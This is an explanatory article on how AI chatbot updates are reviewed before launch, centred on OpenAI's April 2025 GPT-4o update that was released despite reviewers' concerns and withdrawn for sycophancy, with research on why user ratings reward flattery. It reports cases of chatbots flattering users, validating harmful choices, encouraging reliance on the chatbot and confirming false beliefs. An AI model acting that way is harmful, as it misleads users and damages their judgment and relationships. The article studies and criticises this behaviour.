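# Who can stop an AI model launch when behavior reviews and A/B tests disagree

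## How a chatbot update is tested before release

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to reply to what users type. Companies change the model behind the chatbot several times a year, often without changing its name. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Most such changes sound modest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut back on teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…", and a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made answers easier to read. Sometimes the company cannot say what changed. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that people tended to prefer the newest GPT-4o, based on experiments and feedback, but that it was still researching how to describe the difference.

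A small change to ChatGPT reaches a large audience, which OpenAI put at 500 million people a week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from spring 2025. So before a new version replaces the old one, staff run a series of tests on it and talk to it themselves, then try it on a small share of live users.

### What an update changes

An update trains an existing model further. The fullest public account of how one company does this is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Engineers start with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant, and train it on good answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts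 the model to favor the higher-rated kind of response.

A reward signal is one source of those ratings. One signal might score whether the answer to a math problem is right, another whether a response is safe or fits the company's rules for behavior. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can also be a signal. OpenAI gives the signals different weights. If thumbs-up clicks get more weight, the model will shift toward answers that earn them, which are usually helpful but sometimes just pleasant. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses.

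Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into a single model, the launch candidate. The candidate needs its own testing because changes that looked harmless individually may have unintended effects together.

### The review stages

In May 2025 OpenAI described the checks that a candidate update went through before it was released to all users. The description groups the checks by category more than by order, but the live test on users clearly came after the safety checks.

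Offline evaluations are tests on fixed sets of prompts, run before any user sees the model. OpenAI's evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company used the scores to estimate how useful people would find the model. The AI newsletter Interconnects described them as a mix of public benchmarks, such as the science test GPQA, and similar private tests. Because the prompts stay the same, engineers can compare the old and new models directly, but the tests only cover what someone thought to write a prompt for.

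Before each launch, OpenAI staff spent a lot of time talking to the candidate model, looking for problems that automated tests and user data might miss. OpenAI informally called this work "vibe checks". A broader term is behavior review, in which staff or outside testers judge how a model treats users by talking with it. OpenAI's reviewers were experienced model designers who knew the company's behavior rules well, but the company acknowledged that their judgments were partly a matter of taste. A reviewer may find it hard to point to the sentence that led to an opinion. Interconnects, writing from outside the company, likewise observed that odd models are common, that it is hard to pick out exactly what is off, and that relying on qualitative judgment "feels risky".

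A model had to meet a set standard on safety evaluations. Most of these tests dealt with people trying to misuse the model, and some looked at its answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. If a candidate might be among the most capable models anywhere, staff also checked whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. For big launches, OpenAI publishes the results in a system card, a safety report released with the model.

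Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, as an attacker or a mischievous user would. OpenAI had both staff and outsiders do this, but only for frontier models and products that introduced new risks. By that description, OpenAI would normally have released a routine change to a chatbot's tone without red teaming.

The last stage was a small A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Ordinary users first tried the candidate at this stage, although OpenAI later said it would sometimes add an earlier trial for volunteers. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, usage patterns, and which answer users chose when they saw two side by side. A model's win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer its answer. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, for example, it reported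 that expert evaluators preferred the new model's answers to those of the older o1-mini 56% of the time. Those evaluators were not ordinary users, but the win rate is calculated the same way. A common measure of usage is the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week.

### Blocking tests and tracking tests

A bad result stops a launch only if the company has decided in advance that it should. A blocking criterion is a test result or finding that stops a release until someone resolves it, however good the other results are. A tracking test produces a number that engineers compare across versions. If the number gets worse, they may discuss it or plan a fix, but the launch can still go ahead.

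The same test can block a launch or only provide information, depending on how the company uses the result. Suppose the new version of a model makes up facts on 6% of test prompts, up from 5% for the old version. If the company has a rule that this rate may not rise, the launch stops. Without such a rule, the company only records the result.

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said the evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about "direct harms performed by a malicious user". These included a test designed to stop a model that gave out instructions for a weapon. The company also had tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to hold back a launch. It had no launch test for flattery and excessive agreement. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work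 was not yet part of the release process.

The imbalance has a practical cause as well as a difference in priorities. A grader can usually tell whether a model gave someone dangerous instructions. Whether an encouraging reply is too encouraging depends on the plan, the person and what they asked for, and reasonable graders will disagree, which makes it hard to set a threshold. But a blocking criterion doesn't have to be a number. OpenAI accepted this in the same account, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, based on rough measurements or reviewers' impressions if necessary, even when the A/B test looked good.

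### The terms reviewers use

Reviewers usually judge a model against a model spec, a developer's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and revised it most recently in August 2026. It contains principles, rules and short sample exchanges with good and bad replies. In one, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. The good reply points out that the free plan may be enough, while the bad one pushes the paid plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar document called a constitution.

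These documents set targets. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the spec to be up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that it does not claim its models already behave this way. It also pointed to the spec's commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment is harder to check than it looks, because the hours spent in the app rise by the same amount whether or not the extra time helped the user.

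Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, through flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it breaks the traditional 5-7-5 pattern. It also states that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A model can still be kind and acknowledge why someone holds an opinion, as long as it does not adopt the opinion just to agree.

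A reply can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. In another of the spec's examples, a user shows the chatbot a definition of the electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labels a reply that calls the definition great as sycophantic because it is empty reassurance. It also rejects a reply that goes along with the complaint and adds nothing useful. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also counted validating people's doubts and fueling their anger as sycophancy.

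Manipulation means influencing people's beliefs or actions by bypassing or exploiting their judgment. For example, a user who feels misunderstood talks about dropping all their friends, and the chatbot suggests relying on it instead. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a similar exchange under a rule that neither users nor outside developers can switch off. The rule against sycophancy is weaker, a default that a user can override with an explicit request. Elsewhere, the spec mentions hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as ways a model might steer someone.

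Sycophancy and manipulation can overlap. A sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the user, and a manipulative model may use flattery to change what the user thinks or does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and manipulation among the behaviors that people often see as corrosive, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Reviewers cannot tell from a return rate whether users came back for that kind of engagement or because the model flattered or manipulated them.

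Spec conformance is the degree to which a model's answers follow the model spec. For example, if a developer has set up a bot to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three, replying with one haiku conforms and replying with three does not. Guo and Wolfe (2026) give this example in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, where they tested several OpenAI models on 596 short conversations. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as conforming. GPT-4o conformed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Because the specs are public, people outside the companies can run this kind of test too. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against Anthropic's own rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's.

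Neither figure decides a launch by itself. Guo and Wolfe presented their tests as an addition to the safety and capability evaluations OpenAI has long used in release decisions. They named no overall score below which the company would hold a model back, so in the terms above, these are tracking tests.

### When users and reviewers disagree

Behavior reviews and A/B tests often agree, which makes the decision easy. If reviewers like a candidate but users don't, the company has little reason to release it. The harder question is whose judgment decides, and under what rule, when a candidate passes every blocking test and has a higher win rate than the current model, but behavior reviewers object to how it treats users.

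Whose judgment decides a launch and under what rule are separate questions, and a company can answer one without the other. The first is about power. Some person or body has to give sign-off, the formal approval a launch needs, and someone else may hold a veto, the power to stop a launch that others want. Many of the people involved have neither, and can only make a recommendation or help reverse the decision afterwards. The second is about how much weight the reviewers' objection carries. It might be a blocking criterion, one consideration that the person giving sign-off weighs against the A/B test, or a comment that nobody has to answer. A reviewer with no veto could still stop a launch if company rules made a written objection blocking. An executive who takes reviewers seriously could still overrule them every time if the rules only required considering their views.

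A/B tests measure the preferences of many users who bring real problems to the chatbot and are the people the product is for. A handful of designers with similar tastes could easily mistake their own preferences for everyone's good. But A/B tests are a poor check on sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with, and a candidate model can win by becoming more flattering as well as by becoming more helpful. If reviewers object that the new model flatters people, its popularity with users does not answer the objection.

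## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o despite its reviewers' doubts and withdrew it within days. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own postmortem, published on May 2, 2025 with the description of its release process, and from a New York Times investigation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval while others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

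### How HH won

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had previously worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. By his account, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The decision was controversial at the time, and he recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success.

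Engineers made many versions of the new GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither the article nor OpenAI's postmortem includes the size of HH's lead, the number of users in the test or how long it ran.

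HH also had to go through a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team had spent years helping to make ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot and more like an empathetic friend, so it was hardly opposed to warmth in general. Its complaint also cast doubt on the A/B result, because a model that pushes to prolong conversations may bring people back more often without helping them any more than the old one did.

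In its postmortem, OpenAI framed the decision as whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and good A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, HH, because the users who had tried it responded well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes".

The newspaper's version also suggests that, if several candidates reached the A/B tests, OpenAI could perhaps have released a runner-up with weaker user numbers and fewer objections. OpenAI's framing leaves out this option. Neither account includes the reviewers' opinions of the other finalists, which may have had the same fault.

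### Release and reversal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality."

Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, includes a more worrying case. A user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. These examples show how far the model could go, but not how often it behaved this way, because users chose which replies to post.

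OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The same day, ChatGPT teams set up a war room in San Francisco to work out what had gone wrong.

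The previous version, known inside OpenAI as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI told users that GG was more balanced, which was probably true compared with HH. But Altman wrote on X that the last two or so updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He did not name GG, but it was the update immediately before HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further than GG because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

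Evidence from one user's chats points the same way. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a wrongful-death suit over the suicide of a 24-year-old Canadian woman in July 2025, quotes a conversation from April 21, three days before the HH rollout began. She had written that her girlfriend's mother was mad at her, and GPT-4o, which had only her account, replied that "if she's mad that's on her". A single exchange selected by her family's lawyers proves little about GG in general, but it is the kind of validation that the reviewers objected to in HH, and it came from an earlier version unless she was in the A/B test.

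The choice of GG matters beyond the cleanup. The Times found nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. HH can hardly explain most of them, because it was live for everyone for only a few days. GG was the ordinary ChatGPT before and after HH. It was also the natural baseline for HH, and a reviewer who compares a candidate with an already flattering model will notice only the additional flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't mention any reviewers objecting to GG before its release.

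### What went wrong in training

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, improve memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a person's past conversations, and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The change that drew the most attention was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

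An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal itself. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can reply frankly or flatteringly. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. The thumbs signal, which tracks what users like, scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal gets 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal 30%, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.62, and training on prompts like this one pushes the model toward frankness. If the split moves to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60, and training pushes the model toward flattery. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training, and two changes can do so together when neither would alone.

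OpenAI's other statements mostly fit this explanation. In a short notice before the postmortem, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using that feedback. According to the Times, the staff in the war room concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

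Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, gave a different explanation on X, writing that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI said that changing the system prompt on Sunday night quickly removed much of the harm. But if the prompt had been the whole problem, the company would have had little reason to withdraw the model the next day. Memory is a less likely cause, because OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

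Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently collected thumbs data for a couple of years before using it in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, researchers also showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices.

The A/B test was a weaker check on HH because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then tested whether users approved. A good result confirmed that the training had worked as designed, but not that approval was the right thing to train for. The vibe check was the part of the process least tied to what users liked, and Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests override it.

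### What the reviewers said

OpenAI and the Times disagree about how clear the warning was. The company wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its internal hands-on testing. It said some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some indicated that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. They say this happened before the decision to launch.

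The decision to launch looks worse if the reviewers had named sycophancy than if they could say only that the tone seemed wrong. Many companies would overrule a vague unease when the numbers are good. An objection to sycophancy would have been a specific claim that the model was breaking a published rule, because the Model Spec already prohibited flattering users.

Both statements could be literally true. A discussion on Slack might not count as a flag in hands-on testing, and OpenAI's sentence covers only that testing. The company also admitted that it had discussed sycophancy risks in GPT-4o "for a while". It wrote a week after the launch, when memories were fresh, but it had reasons to play down the warning. The newspaper's sources were recalling events from months earlier, and some may have wanted to show that their own side had been right. Even so, three people described the same channel,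 and the team member's complaint about excessive validation fairly describes sycophancy, whether or not anyone used the word. The Times account is more believable on this point, though the messages themselves would settle the matter.

Warning signs appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded them to a few lieutenants. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the new behavior "on our radar".

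OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. One was in development, according to the Times, and after HH the company decided it had to speed up that work. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law's brief points to two public collections of test prompts that any developer could have used. A bad score on such a test would not have blocked HH automatically, but the reviewers would have had a number to set against the A/B result, which might have strengthened their case.

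The accounts also emphasize different things about users. OpenAI wrote about users liking the model, while the Times reporters focused on the daily return rate and its commercial importance. Hannah Wong, a company spokesperson, told them that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". HH is a good example of why a higher return rate doesn't always mean that a model is more useful.

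### Who made the decision

Neither account names the person who approved HH. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch the model" and that this was the wrong call. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify Turley as the executive overseeing the update but do not say he had the final say, and they quote Altman only announcing it. In July 2025, the Georgetown brief listed how the update was approved and who was accountable for authorizing it among its open questions.

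Court cases have since produced sworn testimony and detailed allegations about how OpenAI launches models, but the parts about launch approvals mostly concern other releases. In May 2026, the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard a video deposition from Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman once wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. The incident involved an earlier model, so it is evidence about how firmly OpenAI followed its own review rules, but not about who chose HH.

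The lawsuits make broader allegations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "has personally chosen which ChatGPT features are greenlit and put into production". If so, he would be the most likely person to have approved HH. But that sentence has no source attached, and the state makes all its allegations, except those about the defendants' public statements, "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not claim to know them firsthand. The state also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time before the original GPT-4o launch in May 2024, almost a year before HH. Tech Justice Law makes the same claim about the 2024 launch in the Carrier case, but its passage on the April 2025 update does not name anyone who approved it.

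Lawsuits and a state investigation may bring out more. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen M. Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). If the suits proceed, the families' lawyers can demand internal documents, which could include the Slack channel and any record of the launch approval. In June, 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, eight states sued, arguing that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI has called the sycophancy in HH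 unintended, so who knew about the reviewers' objections, and when, could matter a good deal in these cases.

### What OpenAI promised

In its late April notice, OpenAI had said that it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also planned to let people choose among several default personalities and to explore "democratic" ways of gathering opinions on how ChatGPT should behave. These measures would not necessarily have stopped HH, because a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that flatters them.

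The postmortem of May 2 dealt with the launch process itself. OpenAI made these commitments:

- For each launch, it would explicitly approve the model's behavior, weighing both numbers and reviewers' impressions. This was how it meant to carry out its promise to let behavior problems block a launch despite a good A/B test.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would count for more in final decisions. OpenAI said they already did for red teaming and high-level safety checks.
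- Some updates would go through the early trial with volunteers, which OpenAI called an "alpha" phase.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would get better at testing whether models follow the Model Spec. It already had extensive tests for areas such as privacy and disallowed content, but was less confident about others.
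- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so apart from posts like Altman's it had said little about it.

According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for outsiders to verify the fixes. Later launches make it easier to judge how far OpenAI kept its promises.

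The commitment on approving behavior goes furthest, because it would have changed the decision on HH. In April the reviewers' impressions did not outweigh the evaluations and the A/B test. Under the new rule, such impressions could be enough to stop a launch even when the test results were good. But OpenAI did not say who would give the approval, how strong an objection had to be, or whether it would stand if an executive disagreed. OpenAI could technically keep the promise by having the same people who approved HH consider the reviewers' concerns and launch anyway.

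## What A/B tests measure and what they miss

OpenAI chose HH because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it. Both measures average over everyone in a test and depend on what people do soon after reading an answer. They are good evidence on some questions, such as whether a new version explains a spreadsheet formula more clearly, but poor evidence on whether it gives sound advice about a marriage.

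### How the numbers are computed

An A/B test splits users at random, so the two groups in a large test will be alike in nearly every respect except the model they talk to. If their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the model is very likely the cause.

If users pick the candidate's answer in 5,200 of 10,000 side-by-side comparisons, its win rate is 52%.

That margin looks thin, so an analyst checks whether luck could explain it. If users had no preference, each pick would be like a coin toss, and the win rate over 10,000 tosses would usually land within about half a percentage point of 50%. This typical gap is called the standard error, and it equals the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.005. A 52% win rate is four standard errors above 50%, or z = 4. By convention, analysts take a result seriously when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because luck alone produces a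 gap that large only one time in 20, and a z of 4 less than one time in 10,000.

The public leaderboard LM Arena works on the same principle, scoring AI models by which of two answers its visitors choose. OpenAI staff follow it closely, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

With thumbs ratings, users judge one answer without comparing it to another. The usual summary is the positivity rate, which is thumbs-up clicks divided by all clicks, up and down. If a model writes a million replies and gets 8,000 thumbs up and 2,000 thumbs down, its positivity rate is 80%, but 99% of the replies have no rating, and the people who click may differ from those who don't.

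Suppose 100,000 people get each version of a model, and 42% of those with the old version come back the next day, compared with 42.6% of those with the new one. No single user would notice the difference, but with groups this large the z-score is about 2.7, so the analyst would report a statistically significant gain.

Users choose between side-by-side responses in seconds, click thumbs up or down during a conversation or just after it, and, if they return, do so within days. None of these measures depends on whether the model's advice worked out a month later.

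### Users' choices as training data

Developers can also train models on these choices. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had trained its models on preference data under the internal name LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". This appears to be the training on pairs of answers that The Decoder described.

Companies usually train on such choices in three steps. They first collect pairs of answers and record which one the user picked. They then train a second program, called a preference model, to score the picked answer higher than the rejected one. Finally, they use the preference model's scores as a reward signal to train the chatbot.

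A small bias can spread in the second step. If users picked the more flattering answer somewhat more often, the preference model will learn to score flattery higher, even on prompts for which no user compared answers, including ones where flattery does harm.

In a December 2025 memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the Journal reported. Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would rely on user feedback to raise engagement even if that increased sycophancy. The quoted phrase doesn't establish that, because a company could also make better use of the signals by filtering out the flattery.

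Keeping ratings out of training would not remove the pressure entirely. A company that tests several versions, as OpenAI did before HH, and releases the one users like best is still selecting for whatever users like. The pressure is weaker than in training, because the company can only choose among the versions it has made. But it adds up over several updates, since each winner becomes the starting point for the next.

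### What the metrics get right

A company that ignored A/B tests would probably make worse chatbots, because reviewers at a company like OpenAI are unlikely to think of everything users ask about. If a new version gets worse at translating Tagalog, users who need Tagalog will choose its answers less often, even if no one on the review team speaks the language.

A/B tests can also cover far more conversations than reviewers can. If 20 reviewers each hold 50 conversations with a candidate model, there is a 37% chance that none of them will see a fault that turns up in one conversation in 1,000. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so a test on 1% of them would cover 8 million people.

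A higher return rate can also mean, as OpenAI says, that people found the chatbot useful. Someone who gets working code on Monday has a good reason to come back on Tuesday. For tasks like this, where users can check the answer themselves, their choices are a fair guide to quality, and reviewers have little basis for overruling them.

One can also reasonably object to treating people's preferences as a problem to correct. An adult who wants a warm, encouraging chatbot isn't making a mistake, and a reviewer who prefers a dry one has no special authority. The difficulty comes when users can't tell a good answer from a pleasing one, which is common when they ask for personal advice because they often have only their own side of the story.

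### Why flattery scores well

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants all behaved sycophantically across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on people's choices between answers, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

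Later work suggests that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of openly available models from five families, from base models through training on example answers and on preferences. It found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version trained further. That training uses example answers as well as preferences, so a company that stopped using thumbs data would probably still have models that cave in.

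Early research also mostly examined models' answers without asking how people saw them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticized this in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, pointing out that sycophancy occurs between a speaker and a listener. The listener's reaction matters for a launch decision because it determines the A/B result.

The best experiments on how people react to sycophantic AI are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first compared advice from 11 AI models with human advice. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, the models approved 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose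 posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply, which either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers made two chatbots, both running on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

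People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The gaps were larger when participants read about an imagined dispute. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a supportive one.

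The same people rated the sycophantic version's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments, and in the live chat they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. Win rates, thumbs clicks and return rates are meant to capture these opinions, which here favored the model that made people worse at handling a conflict. The participants did not seem to notice the sycophancy. In the earlier version of the paper, they described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

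The experiments have weaknesses that matter for launches. They compared a chatbot that always approved with one that always disapproved, and included no balanced version. Many people would rather not talk to a machine that calls them immoral, so some of the preference for the approving chatbot may be a preference for politeness. The researchers tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval, which makes a fair middle version hard to write. Participants also only rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they would come back, while OpenAI counts the people who do. Nobody can work out from those ratings how much flattery would change a real return rate.

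A new version of a model could win an A/B test by flattering users in a small share of conversations. Suppose it is exactly as good as the old version, except that it flatters people who ask for personal advice. Those requests make up 5% of comparisons, and the new version wins 70% of them. It wins 50% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 51%, and over 10,000 comparisons the z-score is 2, just enough to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The company might conclude that the model had become slightly better in general. Separating the results by topic would reveal the problem only to someone who suspected that a high win rate on personal advice could be a bad sign.

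### How Claude users rated harmful conversations

Experiments with paid participants can only suggest what real users do, but Anthropic has evidence from its own product. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI classifiers in *Who's in Charge?* to look for what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They count a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what the person did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these effects.

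The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and in others it wrote complete romantic messages and advised how many hours to wait before sending them.

The researchers sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down from late 2024 to late 2025. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment positively more often than the average conversation. This held for all three types of disempowerment potential and across different topics.

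The researchers also looked at a much smaller group of conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already. If the user had come to believe something false, the positivity rate was still above average. If the user had acted on the chatbot's advice, or adopted its moral judgment, against their own values, the rate was well below average. The researchers attribute the low ratings to regret, which often appeared in those conversations. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". Users with a false belief didn't feel this regret, because they still believed it.

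So the ratings worked as a warning when users could see the damage. The dangerous faults are those users don't recognize, which can raise a candidate model's score. A reviewer could spot the problem at once in a transcript where a user becomes convinced of a conspiracy.

The evidence is limited because the ratings covered whole conversations, so nobody can tell which reply prompted the rating. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who come to a chatbot wanting a definite verdict may rate any long, involved conversation highly. The share of flagged conversations in the thumbs data rose during 2025, which could reflect new versions of Claude or a change in who was giving ratings. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from publishing a result that reflects poorly on a signal the whole industry uses.

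Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would correct for what users like. They trained the model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, a broader target than users' approval. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little when they selected from more answers. The preference model was therefore less biased toward such answers than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to reduce them. A company that wants training to reduce this behavior will have to reward the reduction directly.

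### Does more use mean more benefit?

An A/B test that measures return rate counts another visit as a good result. The largest controlled trial of regular chatbot use gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

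People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month than those who used it less, and they socialized less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more likely to use it compulsively. The researchers adjusted for people's scores on these measures early in the study, so the pattern doesn't simply come from lonely people signing up and talking more.

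But participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, and someone whose month was going badly might have turned to it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether chatbot use made people lonelier overall. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, which might have been due to the season.

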